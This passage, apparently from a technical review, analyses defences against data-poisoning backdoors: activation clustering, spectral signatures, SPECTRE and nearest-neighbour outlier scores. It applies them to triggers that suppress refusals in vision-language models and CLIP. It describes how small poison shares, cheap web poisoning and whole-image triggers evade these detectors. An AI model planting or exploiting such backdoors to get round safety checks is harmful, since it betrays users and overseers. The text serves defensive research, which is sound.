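Exclusionary reclassification gave the right answer every time. Relative cluster size is less dependable, since the clean merged digits split 30/70 and the poisoned warning signs split 29/71. The silhouette scores also overlap, with poisoned warning signs scoring 0.09, the same as clean ones, and the poisoned 2s scoring lower than the clean 1s. A threshold of 0.12 would have caught eight of the ten poisoned classes with no false alarms, but no one could have known to choose it without seeing the scores first.

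### What a VLM defender would need

To find a planted trigger for compliance in the same way, a defender needs a training set to inspect and a way to divide it into classes. Poisoned examples must also make up a sizeable share of their class, and the difference between them and the clean examples must be the main division within it. These conditions all held in Chen and colleagues' experiments, partly by design.

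Because activation clustering needs a training set, it cannot detect optimised perturbations or ordinary pictures, and many defenders cannot use it. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) point out in *Watch the Weights* that developers often release a model's weights without its full training data. According to *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024), the data that teach models to follow instructions and refuse requests remain largely proprietary. The method is therefore available mainly to developers and to companies that fine-tune a model on data they have collected.

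Those defenders have no ready-made classes, because a VLM's training examples come with written responses instead of labels. Two examples rarely have identical responses, so grouping by response would produce thousands of classes with one member each.

### "Refused" and "complied" as classes

An obvious substitute is to sort the examples by whether the response refuses or complies. A backdoor that suppresses refusals fits this scheme fairly well, because its poisoned examples are harmful requests that would normally be refused, but the attacker has paired them with answers that comply. The "refused" group corresponds to the stop signs and the "complied" group to the speed limits.

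Exclusionary reclassification also carries over. The defender would fine-tune the model again without a suspect cluster, then count how many of the removed requests it answers and how many it refuses. But this works only if the cluster is mostly poison. Suppose a cluster holds 200 poisoned examples and 1,800 ordinary ones. Even if the new model refuses all 200 and answers all the others, the ratio of answers to refusals is 1,800/200 = 9, and the cluster passes as clean. The test could also fail on a mostly poisoned cluster if the model tends to answer harmful requests, as the untouched LLaVA-1.5-7B did with more than a third of those in *BackdoorVLM*.

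The "refused" class contains several kinds of refusal. Von Recum and colleagues sorted refusals into 16 categories, some for things a model should not do, such as revealing private information, and others for things it cannot do, such as answering a question with missing context. They let the categories overlap because one refusal can have several reasons. For instance, a text-only model asked for a graphic image may refuse both because of the content and because it can't produce images. Splitting this class with 2-means could easily separate "should not" refusals from "cannot" refusals rather than poisoned examples from clean ones.

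The problem is more serious for the "complied" class because any poisoned examples would be there. The class includes every caption, translation, sum and recipe in the training set. A VLM must answer each kind of request differently, so its activations should separate many kinds of ordinary example within the class. Chen and colleagues' result with merged digits might suggest that such variety is harmless, but their explanation for it does not apply here, because their classifier never had to distinguish a 7 from an 8.

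A defender could narrow the class by using another model to pick out harmful requests, then keeping only those with compliant answers. This nearly solves the problem without clustering. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) built fine-tuning data from three kinds of example: harmless requests with answers, harmful requests with refusals, and harmful requests with a trigger and an answer. In data like these, every answered harmful request is poisoned, so a text filter would find the poisoned examples directly.

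Real data would also contain borderline requests that deserve an answer. Clustering might help separate these from the poison because the poison would no longer be a tiny minority. None of the studies in this section tests that combination, which would miss poison that contains no harmful request. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack that alters only image-caption pairs but makes ordinary images trigger jailbreak behaviour.

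### Why small shares of poison fail

Without such a filter, the poison would be a very small part of "complied". In *BackdoorVLM*'s main jailbreak tests, the poison was about 1% of the whole training set. Chen and colleagues never tested less than 10%. A simple calculation illustrates why this difference matters so much for 2-means.

Assume that the clean activations form a round Gaussian cloud, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The poison forms a similar cloud whose centre is a distance δ away, and it makes up a share q of the class. If a split divides the data into shares p and 1 − p whose centres are a distance d apart, it reduces the average squared distance to the nearest centre by

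p(1 − p) d²

Separating the poison from the clean data therefore gains q(1 − q)δ². The alternative is to cut the cloud in half in some direction unrelated to the poison. The average of each half of a bell curve lies about 0.8 standard deviations from the middle, so the two centres are 1.6 apart and the gain is ½ · ½ · 1.6² ≈ 0.64. The exact value is 2/π. The poison split gains more only if

δ > √(2 / (π q(1 − q)))

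| Share of poison in the class | Distance needed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 33% | 1.7 |
| 10% | 2.7 |
| 5% | 3.7 |
| 1% | 8.0 |
| 0.1% | 25 |

2-means can fail to separate a group that makes up 1% of the points, even if each one is 8 standard deviations from the centre and would be an obvious outlier on its own. The algorithm chooses the split that most reduces the total squared distance from points to their cluster centres, and so few points can't contribute much to that reduction.

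These distances are minimums, because 2-means can also group the poison with the nearest part of the clean data. At 10% poison and a distance of 2.7 standard deviations, a boundary halfway between the two centres would put almost as many clean examples as poisoned ones on the poison's side. At 4 standard deviations, about 70% of the smaller cluster would be poison. With 1% poison, the best split isolates the poison only when the distance is at least about 9 standard deviations.

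Poisoned examples must be even farther from the ordinary ones if the ordinary answers already form natural groups. If the ordinary answers formed two equal groups, such as captions and recipes, 4 standard deviations apart, separating them would gain about ½ · ½ · 4² = 4. Poison with a 1% share would then have to be about 20 standard deviations away for separating it to gain as much. Asking for more than two clusters could isolate smaller groups, but the defender would have to judge more clusters and retrain for each one.

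Attackers don't need to poison a large share of the training data. Souly and colleagues trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make all of them write gibberish after a trigger phrase. For the largest model, those documents were 0.00016% of the training text. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the amount of clean data. An attacker's 250 examples would be 1% of a class of 25,000 and 0.1% of a class of 250,000. Based on the figures in the table, the larger class would roughly triple the distance needed for detection without making the attack much harder.

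These were text-only models, so 250 may not be the right number for an image trigger. The small patch in *BackdoorVLM*, for example, worked well only at a poisoning rate of about 5%. If both triggers moved the activations equally far, a defender would have a better chance of catching the patch at that rate than a whole photograph at 1%.

### Tests on generative models

Zhong and Raghunathan looked for a refusal backdoor in the activations of a language model. The model refused harmful requests unless they included a trigger phrase. They took 313 harmful requests and 313 similar harmless ones, and recorded every layer's activations as the model began its reply. They then added harmful requests with the trigger and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance.

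The first two directions separated the triggered requests from the rest when there were 313 of them, a third of the total, but not when there were only 10, or 1.6%. Like 2-means, this analysis favours whatever produces the most variation across the whole dataset. The experiment also showed that splitting requests into harmful and harmless is a poor guide to which ones contain the trigger.

In *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested CUBE, a method closely related to activation clustering that clusters the model's hidden states. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on four question-answering datasets in which 10% of the examples contained a trigger, either odd words or a whole sentence. The poisoned answers were the correct ones with a malicious link added at the end.

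CUBE found all the poison in every one of the 12 combinations of dataset and attack, and models trained on the remaining data never produced the link. However, its F1 ranged from 0.25 to 0.70 because it also flagged many clean examples. An F1 of 0.25 with no poison missed means only about 14% of the flagged examples were poisoned. Since 10% of the data was poison, CUBE must have discarded roughly 69% of the dataset. On one dataset, accuracy on ordinary questions fell from about 47% to 38–39%.

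A possible reason is that poison was not the main division in the data. In Wu and colleagues' plots, the clean examples formed two distant clusters, and so did the poisoned ones. A defender with plenty of data might accept losing two thirds of it to remove the backdoor. But these triggers were conspicuous, and the share of poisoned examples was ten times that in *BackdoorVLM*'s main jailbreak tests.

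### A study of AI code generators

The least favourable results come from Improta (2025), *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, which used poison without a trigger. Each training example paired a task description with Python code for that task. The poisoned examples kept the original description but used code that did the same job with a security flaw. Improta fine-tuned three models, CodeBERT, CodeT5+ and AST-T5, on sets with 0% to 20% poison, then tried four combinations of dimension reduction and clustering.

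Even with 20% of the data poisoned, the best F1 was 0.34 for CodeT5+ and 0.40 for AST-T5. Flagging everything would score 0.33 at that rate, with full recall and 20% precision. CodeBERT's scores were often close to zero.

Clustering also flagged clean data as poisoned. When no data was poisoned, accuracy ranged from 0.39 to 0.99 depending on the model and the combination, so up to 61% of the examples were false alarms. Some of these may result from the lack of a step like exclusionary reclassification to decide whether either cluster was poisoned. Improta describes only extracting, reducing and clustering the activations.

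The study compared clustering with two other detectors, the spectral signature test and Semgrep. The spectral signature test flags the examples furthest out along the directions of greatest variance. Semgrep scans code for known security flaws without using a model's activations.

| Detector | Best F1 at 20% poison | Clean examples flagged when there was no poison |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 0.40 | 1% to 61% |
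| Spectral signature | 0.34 | 10% |
| Semgrep | 0.70 | 8% |

Semgrep had the best F1 at both the 5% and 20% poisoning rates. At 5%, it scored 0.40, compared with 0.19 for the best spectral result. At 20%, it still missed 91 of the 240 poisoned examples.

A planted image trigger should be easier for clustering to find than Improta's poison, because the poisoned examples share a visual feature. The models in the study were also small (CodeT5+ and AST-T5 have about 220 million parameters), and CodeBERT wrote poor code. The study is therefore weak evidence about how well clustering would find a trigger in a VLM's training data. Clustering's false alarms on clean data are more relevant, since they didn't depend on the kind of poison. Semgrep's better results support checking the content of the examples directly, which for refusals means looking for harmful requests that were answered.

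## The spectral signature test

The spectral signature test scores every training example and removes the highest scorers. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) developed it for image classifiers in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. Like activation clustering, it works on the activations of all training examples with the same label. Clustering splits these examples into two groups, but a small number of poisoned examples rarely determines where the split falls.

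### The direction of greatest variance

The activations of one class form a cloud of points. The variance along a direction is the average squared distance of the points from their mean, measured along that direction. A cigar-shaped cloud has a large variance along its length and a small one across it. The covariance matrix Σ gives the variance along any unit vector u as uᵀΣu. The direction with the greatest variance is the top eigenvector of Σ, v.

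A group of poisoned examples far from the rest stretches the cloud towards itself. As an illustration, take a round cloud with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and let 5% of the points be poison with a centre 6 units away. The variance along the line between the two centres is

1 + 0.05 · 0.95 · 6² ≈ 2.7

and it stays at 1 in every direction at right angles to that line, so v points along the line to the poison. The overall mean lies 0.3 units from the clean centre and 5.7 from the poisoned one. Measured along v, the average squared distance from the mean is therefore about 1.1 for clean points and 33.5 for poisoned ones.

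### The algorithm

1. Train the network on the untrusted data.
2. For one class, record the activation aᵢ of each example at a chosen layer and subtract the class mean ā.
3. Stack the results as the rows of a matrix and compute its top right singular vector, which is the same direction v.
4. Give each example the score τᵢ = ((aᵢ − ā) · v)².
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, taking 1.5 times as many as could plausibly be poisoned.
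6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every class, then train a new network from scratch on the remaining data.

The defender has to supply an upper limit on the poisoning rate ε, and the algorithm does not test whether a class contains poison. A defender who sets the limit at 5% discards about 7.5% of the examples in every class, including the clean classes.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 small training photographs in each of ten classes. In one attack, they added a grey pixel to photographs of aeroplanes and labelled them as birds. With 250 such images, equal to 5% of the class, the network classified 74.2% of marked aeroplanes as birds. The test removed all but 57 of the poisoned images, and retraining reduced the rate to 2.0%. The rate for a network trained on clean data was 1.2%, so the remaining 57 images had almost no effect. With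 500 poisoned images, the test left 7, and the rate fell from 89.8% to 1.5% after retraining.

The method failed on the raw pixels because a single changed pixel adds almost nothing to the variation between photographs. The network learns to rely on that pixel because it predicts the label, and this reliance enlarges the pixel's effect on the activations. The larger effect is visible in the singular values, which measure the spread along the directions of greatest variance.

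| Training data | First singular value | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 1,194 | 1,116 | 968 |
| Birds and marked aeroplanes | 1,613 | 1,207 | 1,130 |
| Cats | 1,017 | 892 | 878 |
| Cats and marked cars | 1,884 | 1,031 | 914 |

In both classes, the second and third values with poison are close to the first and second values without it. The poison seems to have added a new direction of variation that is stronger than the natural ones, as the test requires.

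Tran and colleagues also checked whether a more varied class would hide the poisoned images. They merged cats and dogs into one class, "pets", and added marked cars to it. The test removed every poisoned image in all eight runs, and attack success dropped from at least 89.8% to at most 0.3%. But the objection to Chen and colleagues' merged digits applies here too, because training a network to give cats and dogs the same label does little to make it distinguish them.

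### What the lemma guarantees

Tran and colleagues also prove a condition under which the test succeeds. Let D be the distribution of clean activations and W the distribution of poisoned ones. The training data are a mixture of the two, F = (1 − ε)D + εW, with ε below one half and mean μ. D and W are ε-spectrally separable if some threshold t satisfies both

P(|(X − μ) · v| > t) < ε for X drawn from D

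P(|(X − μ) · v| < t) < ε for X drawn from W

where v is the top eigenvector of the covariance of F. At ε = 5%, this means that fewer than 5% of the clean examples lie beyond the threshold and fewer than 5% of the poisoned ones lie within it. Clean examples are so much more numerous that they could still make up nearly half of those beyond the threshold.

The lemma assumes that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. D and W are then ε-spectrally separable if the squared distance between their means is at least

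6σ² / ε

The proof has two steps. Writing Δ for the difference between the means, the covariance of the mixture is

Σ_F = (1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

The first two terms together contribute at most σ² in any direction. Under the lemma's condition, the last term contributes at least 6(1 − ε)σ² along the line between the means, which is more than 3σ². The direction of greatest variance, v, must therefore lie fairly close to that line. For small ε, the two means are still a little over 2σ/√ε apart when projected onto v.

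The second step uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for a distribution of any shape. At most a fraction ε of each group can lie more than σ/√ε from that group's mean. When the means are more than twice that distance apart, a boundary between them leaves only a small share of each group on the wrong side.

Taking the square root of 6/ε gives the distance that the lemma requires.

| Share of poison in the class | Sufficient distance between the means |
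|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7σ |
| 5% | 11σ |
| 1% | 24σ |
| 0.1% | 77σ |
| 0.01% | 245σ |

For *BackdoorVLM*'s main jailbreak tests, which use about 1% poison, the lemma would require a distance of 24σ. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned examples were enough for a text backdoor. In a class of 2.5 million, those examples would make up 0.01%, and the required distance would be 245σ. The answers in the "complied" class are varied, which would also make σ large.

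These distances are sufficient but not necessary. The test may fail at shorter distances, but Tran and colleagues' data include cases where it succeeded. The variance along a direction is the squared singular value divided by the number of examples, so the clean birds have a largest standard deviation of about 17. Adding the marked aeroplanes moved the class mean by 6.2. If there were 500 of them, the number that best fits the table above, the two groups' means were about 68 apart, or 4.0σ. The same calculation gives 5.6σ for the cats and cars. At that share of poison, the lemma guarantees success only at 8.1σ or more, yet the test left only 7 poisoned images among the birds and none among the cats.

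The table also doesn't show that clustering is more sensitive. The distances calculated for clustering were shorter, but they were minimums for a round cloud, while the lemma covers clouds of any shape. In a round cloud with 1% poison, the right split becomes the best one under 2-means at a distance of about 8 standard deviations. At that distance, given far more examples than dimensions, the spectral test would also find the right direction and rank the poison above nearly everything else.

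For a finite training set, Tran and colleagues raise the constant in the lemma from 6 to 10 and also require the number of examples, n, to be on the order of (d log n)/ε, where d is the number of dimensions. The number of poisoned examples, εn, must then be on the order of d log n. With 4,096 dimensions and 5,000 examples, that is about 35,000 before any constant factor. The CIFAR-10 attacks used only 250 or 500 poisoned examples, so the test's success against them is an experimental result that the guarantee doesn't cover.

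### Weak signals and SPECTRE

The direction of greatest variance can also be unrelated to the poison. Suppose clean activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction, perhaps because photographs differ in brightness, and 1 along all the others. Suppose also that 2.4% of the class is poison, 12 units away along one of those other directions. The poison raises the variance there from 1 to about 4.4, far below the variance of 100 along the brightness direction. The test then scores every example by brightness and misses a group that would be obvious along the direction that separates it from the clean examples.

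Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) argue in *SPECTRE* that this is common in real data. They correct for it by rescaling the activations until the clean examples vary equally in all directions, which is called whitening. In the illustration, whitening divides values along the brightness direction by 10, which leaves the poison's direction with the greatest variance.

The defender doesn't know which examples are clean, and a covariance computed from all of them includes the poison. Whitening with that covariance would shrink the signal it is meant to reveal. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimator, which repeatedly drops points that spread the data more than expected under a Gaussian distribution. The number of examples this estimator needs grows with the square of the number of dimensions, so the method first reduces the activations from 4,096 dimensions to at most about 100.

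The last step is a score that takes several directions into account. For a whitened activation h, it is

τ = hᵀQh / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(S − I) / (‖S‖ − 1))

where S is the covariance of all the whitened activations and ‖S‖ is the greatest variance in any direction. At α = 0 every direction counts equally, and as α grows the score depends more and more on the top direction. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4. In a test with 500 poisoned images, scoring by the top direction alone left 118 of them in the data, and α = 4 left none.

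The next table shows the number of poisoned images that each method removed when the attacker labelled marked trucks as deer. Each method removed 1.5 times as many images as the attacker had added. Clustering had an advantage because the researchers specified which cluster held the larger share of poison.

| Trigger and number of poisoned images | Attack success with no defence | Spectral signature | Clustering | SPECTRE |
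|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, 500 | 94% | 471 | 375 | 500 |
| One pixel, 250 | 89% | 103 | 54 | 249 |
| One pixel, 125 | 63% | 0 | 11 | 122 |
| Wave pattern, 500 | 98% | 19 | 151 | 493 |
| Wave pattern, 125 | 91% | 0 | 16 | 123 |

With 125 images carrying the one-pixel trigger, the spectral test removed only clean images, and attack success rose from 63% to 83% after retraining. The test also failed on the wave pattern, even with 500 images, so a trigger that covers the whole picture does not necessarily leave a strong spectral signature.

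Much of SPECTRE's advantage comes from its robust estimator. In a separate comparison, Hayase and colleagues ran SPECTRE with and without the estimator on 250 images that carried the wave pattern.

Without whitening, the method removed 10 of these images. Whitening with the ordinary covariance raised the number to 115, and whitening with the robust estimate raised it to 248. The attacker in that comparison used two versions of the pattern, each on half of the images.

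Hayase and colleagues repeated the attack with other pairs of classes, using three different pixels, each on a third of 125 poisoned images. SPECTRE removed at most one poisoned image for three of the nine pairs. The researchers suspect that the network had merged clean and poisoned examples before the layer where they took the activations. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* later proved, for a simplified setting, that a second model trained on data filtered by SPECTRE doesn't learn the backdoor.

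The Gaussian assumption is the main worry for a VLM, because the robust estimator could treat a rare but legitimate task in "complied", such as reading sheet music, as contamination. The method still needs the training data and an estimate of ε.

### Tests on models that write text

*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) applied the original test to models that write a one-line summary of a Python function. Every poisoned example contained a trigger in the code and the same false summary, which described the function as safe. The study used three kinds of trigger at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, and every attack succeeded 100% of the time without a defence.

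Earlier studies of code models had scored examples along the top 10 directions instead of one. Le and colleagues tried between 1 and 50 directions, two models as the source of the activations, and two removal rates. Another setting beat the customary one in six of the nine scenarios. At 1% poison, average attack success was 10.8% with 10 or more directions and 97.8% with three or fewer. This fits Hayase and colleagues' explanation, since a weak signal is more likely to lie outside the first few directions. At 5% and 10% poison, fewer directions did slightly better, but the differences were small relative to the uncertainty.

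A defender can't pick the best setting this way without knowing the poisoning rate or how well each attack survives. Even a good setting sometimes failed on a more recent model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B. With 1% poison and 50 directions, attack success fell from 100% to 50% for one kind of trigger. For the simplest kind, a fixed piece of code, it stayed at 100% even though the test had removed more than nine tenths of the poison, leaving only about 0.08% of the remaining data poisoned.

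Counting removed examples can therefore make a defence look safer than it is. Across all their settings, Le and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.31 between the share of poison removed and the success of the defence. The share of the remaining data that was clean correlated more strongly with success, at 0.76. In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026), the spectral test removed 70% of the poisoned recordings and 43% of the clean ones, but the attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time.

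Results on image classifiers also vary with the dataset. In *PiDAn* (2022), removing the top-scoring 15% of examples caught less than half of the poisoned images in a large collection of photographs and less than 30% in GTSRB, a set of German road signs. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) planted several backdoors at once and found that, of the established defences it compared, the spectral test did best on CIFAR-10 but failed on GTSRB.

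### Combining the two tests on medical images

If clustering and the spectral test make different mistakes, combining them might work better than using either alone. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, tested this on CIFAR-10 and on PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays with two classes. The trigger was a 3×3-pixel white square.

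The combined score averages the example's spectral rank within its class, from 0 to 1, and a second number that is 1 if clustering flags the example and 0 if it doesn't. Tamang judges the clusters by relative size, with a limit of 35% of the class.

Tamang gives poisoning rates as shares of the whole dataset, but all the poison goes into one class. If that class originally made up a share q of the dataset and the attacker alters a share p of the dataset, the poisoned share of the class becomes p/(q + p). The table includes this share, and its results are averages over five training runs.

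| Dataset and poisoning rate | Poison in target class | Spectral AUROC | Poison caught by clustering | Combined AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST, 1% | 4% | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| PneumoniaMNIST, 5% | 16% | 0.940 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| PneumoniaMNIST, 10% | 28% | 0.894 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 9% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 33% | 0.811 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 50% | 0.545 | 0.0% | 0.545 |

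On PneumoniaMNIST, the combined score beat the spectral score at every poisoning rate, though Tamang did not establish that the combined score beat clustering. In one run at 5% poison, the spectral score had a high AUROC of 0.941, but using it to flag exactly as many X-rays as were poisoned would have caught only 31% of the poisoned ones.

Both tests fail in the last row, even though the backdoor worked 97.2% of the time. Tamang attributes clustering's failure to the 35% rule. Half of the target class was poisoned, so if the two clusters matched the clean and poisoned images, neither was small enough to flag. In the saved results, clustering flagged nothing in any class, but Tamang did not check whether the clusters matched the two groups.

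Tamang does not explain why the spectral test fails, but the formula for the score suggests a likely cause. If the two centres are a distance δ apart along v, the clean centre lies εδ from the overall mean and the poisoned centre lies (1 − ε)δ from it. With 9% poison in the class, the poisoned centre is about ten times as far out as the clean one. With 33% it is twice as far, and with 50% the distances are equal, so squaring them gives both groups similar scores. Tran and colleagues' lemma excludes this last case by requiring ε to be below one half. The AUROC values fit this explanation, declining almost steadily as the poisoned share of the class grows.

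*SCRUB-FL* (2026), a recent defence that includes the test, scores examples by the projection without squaring it. That would put two equal groups on opposite sides of the mean, but the sign doesn't show which group is poisoned, because v and −v describe the same direction.

The same problem could affect a defender who looks for a refusal backdoor by first narrowing the "complied" class to harmful requests that were answered. Poisoned examples could easily make up more than half of that smaller class. The legitimate answers would then be the outliers, and the test would remove them first.

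Tamang also found false alarms on clean CIFAR-10 data. Clustering flagged 3.0% and 3.5% of the images in two of the five runs without poison, and none in the other three. The runs differed only in their random seed, and Tamang has no explanation for the different results.

### Running the test on user queries

All these experiments apply the test to training data, where an optimised perturbation leaves no trace. A company that runs a VLM might instead apply it to its log of user queries. None of the studies above did this, so what follows is a thought experiment.

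Suppose the log holds 10,000 queries that the model answered, and 500 of them contain the same refusal-suppressing image with different harmful requests. The company records the activations at the last position before each reply and computes v. If the image moves all 500 activations in the same direction, as Wei and colleagues' measurements suggest it might, those queries could form a group far from the rest and get the highest scores. The company would not need to know about the image beforehand.

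Suppose another 500 queries come from an insurance firm whose staff upload claim forms with the firm's logo at the top. These queries share a logo, a layout and probably a style of question. They could stand out as much as the harmful ones, because the score measures distance along a direction of high variance, not harm. Le and colleagues similarly suggest that, in code, ordinary properties such as length can push clean examples into the flagged group.

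The behavioural test can distinguish a harmless logo from an image that suppresses refusals, since the logo should not lower refusals when the company attaches it to a fixed set of harmful requests. The company would use the spectral scores only to choose which images to test. Testing the 100 most suspicious images for a drop in refusals from 90% to 80% would take about 47,000 replies, instead of 7.4 million for all 10,000.

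Searching for duplicates is simpler and more reliable than the spectral test for finding exact copies of one file. The spectral test would be more useful if the attacker cropped the image each time or put the same overlay on different photographs. The image would also have to appear often. If it appears 100 times in a log of a million queries, it makes up 0.01% of the data, and the lemma requires a distance of 245σ for that share.

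The test cannot work on a single query, because the mean of one activation is the activation itself. Subtracting it gives a score of zero whatever the image contains. With two queries, both activations are equally far from their mean, so their scores are identical. A service that has to decide before it replies must compare the new activation with a direction or threshold computed from earlier data, as detectors for individual queries do.

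## Tests for poisoned data that need no class labels

Activation clustering and the spectral signature test need class labels, which VLM training data lacks. Several newer methods don't. Researchers have tested these methods on CLIP (a type of image encoder that many VLMs use), text-only language models, and complete VLMs. Results for one kind of model may not hold for the others.

### Poison in CLIP's training data

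CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together on captioned pictures from the web. Training moves each picture's vector towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To classify a picture, a user compares its vector with those of captions such as "a photo of a banana" and picks the closest.

An attacker can add a small patch to some of the training pictures and give them captions about bananas. The trained encoder then places any picture with the patch near the banana captions. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) report in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* that poisoning 0.01% of the data is enough, while attacks on ordinary classifiers generally need 1% to 10%. They cite an estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01% of a web dataset for $10 by buying expired domains that its image links still point to. Poisoning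 0.1% would cost about $10,000.

The two classic tests fail when the poisoned share is this small, but Huang and colleagues found that a small share helps a detector that compares each example only with its nearest neighbours. The poisoned pictures have a strong feature in common, so the encoder places them close together and far from the clean pictures. A random sample of 2,048 examples contains only 0.2 poisoned ones on average. A poisoned picture that does land in the sample is therefore usually the only one, and its nearest neighbours are distant clean pictures.

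### The simplified local outlier factor

The simplest score is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, d_k. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) divides that distance by the same distance for each of the neighbours and takes the average:

SLOF_k(q) = (1/k) Σ d_k(q) / d_k(o), summed over the k nearest neighbours o of the point q

A score near 1 means q lies in a region about as crowded as its neighbours' regions. A high score means q is much more isolated than they are.

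As an illustration, take five points on a line, at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and let k = 2.

| Point | Two nearest neighbours | d₂ | SLOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 2 | 2 | ½ (2/1 + 2/1) = 2 |
| 1 | 0 and 2 | 1 | ½ (1/2 + 1/1) = 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 | ½ (1/1 + 1/2) = 0.75 |
| 3 | 2 and 1 | 2 | ½ (2/1 + 2/1) = 2 |
| 10 | 3 and 2 | 8 | ½ (8/2 + 8/1) = 6 |

The point at 10 stands out. If there were three points at 9, 10 and 11 instead, each point's two nearest neighbours would be in that group, and none would score above 1.5. Outliers that form a group can therefore be missed. Small random samples help because they break up the group.

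Dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO) adjusts the formula for the way density depends on dimension. Doubling the radius around a point takes in about twice as many points if the data lie along a line, four times as many on a surface, and 2^m times as many in m dimensions. A ratio of distances therefore has to be raised to the power m to become a ratio of densities:

DAO_k(q) = (1/k) Σ (d_k(q) / d_k(o))^m(o)

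Here m(o) is the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) around the neighbour o. If F(r) is the share of points within distance r of o, the LID is the limit of r · F′(r) / F(r) as r goes to zero. If F(r) = c·r^m, the LID is m. With m = 1 everywhere, DAO is the same as SLOF. For the distances in the table, changing m from 1 to 2 would raise the isolated point's score from 6 to 40, but the score of the point at 0 only from 2 to 4.

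### How the detectors compared

Huang and colleagues trained CLIP models on poisoned versions of CC3M, a public set of captioned web images. They could still download 2.3 million of the images. They drew random batches of 2,048 examples and scored each image against the other images and captions in its batch, with k = 16.

They compared the local methods with an isolation forest, a standard outlier detector that compares each example with the data as a whole, and with three detectors made for backdoors. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) flags the examples with the lowest loss during training. Cognitive Distillation (CD) finds the smallest part of an image that produces the same output and uses its size as the score. SafeCLIP, a method for training CLIP safely on untrusted data, includes a step that picks out risky examples.

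The two tables give the AUROC of each detector. The image encoder in the first is ResNet-50, an older type of network.

| Attack (poisoning rate) | ABL | CD | SafeCLIP | LID | Isolation forest | Distance d_k | SLOF | DAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (0.01%) | 0.279 | 0.972 | 0.834 | 0.993 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Patch, true captions (0.07%) | 0.635 | 0.487 | 0.469 | 0.882 | 0.940 | 0.968 | 0.971 | 0.971 |
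| Colour filter (0.1%) | 0.617 | 0.983 | 0.464 | 0.611 | 0.994 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Warping (0.1%) | 0.561 | 0.992 | 0.858 | 0.571 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Faint overlay (0.1%) | 0.601 | 0.996 | 0.570 | 0.549 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Wave pattern (0.1%) | 0.569 | 0.991 | 0.822 | 0.540 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Optimised trigger (0.1%) | 0.589 | 0.976 | 0.843 | 0.430 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
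| Three triggers, one target (0.1%) | 0.473 | 0.993 | 0.810 | 0.949 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Three triggers, several targets (0.1%) | 0.532 | 0.953 | 0.781 | 0.971 | 0.983 | 0.985 | 0.987 | 0.988 |
| One chosen picture (0.01%) | 0.554 | 1.000 | 0.817 | 0.806 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The second table is for ViT-B/16, a transformer like the encoders in most current VLMs.

| Attack (poisoning rate) | ABL | CD | SafeCLIP | LID | Isolation forest | Distance d_k | SLOF | DAO |
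|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (0.1%) | 0.292 | 0.084 | 0.859 | 0.454 | 0.884 | 0.985 | 0.964 | 0.953 |
| Patch, true captions (0.07%) | 0.578 | 0.503 | 0.442 | 0.703 | 0.547 | 0.692 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Colour filter (0.1%) | 0.589 | 0.954 | 0.618 | 0.255 | 0.924 | 0.991 | 0.977 | 0.968 |
| Warping (0.1%) | 0.345 | 0.457 | 0.846 | 0.387 | 0.898 | 0.985 | 0.966 | 0.956 |
| Faint overlay (0.1%) | 0.654 | 0.964 | 0.476 | 0.129 | 0.892 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.845 |
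| Wave pattern (0.1%) | 0.572 | 0.801 | 0.614 | 0.176 | 0.898 | 0.993 | 0.973 | 0.961 |
| Optimised trigger (0.1%) | 0.292 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.888 | 0.783 | 0.912 | 0.944 | 0.943 |
| Three triggers, one target (0.1%) | 0.239 | 0.619 | 0.821 | 0.732 | 0.877 | 0.955 | 0.966 | 0.966 |
| Three triggers, several targets (0.1%) | 0.303 | 0.517 | 0.796 | 0.779 | 0.731 | 0.783 | 0.862 | 0.868 |
| One chosen picture (0.01%) | 0.588 | 0.546 | 0.920 | 0.790 | 0.819 | 0.957 | 0.985 | 0.982 |

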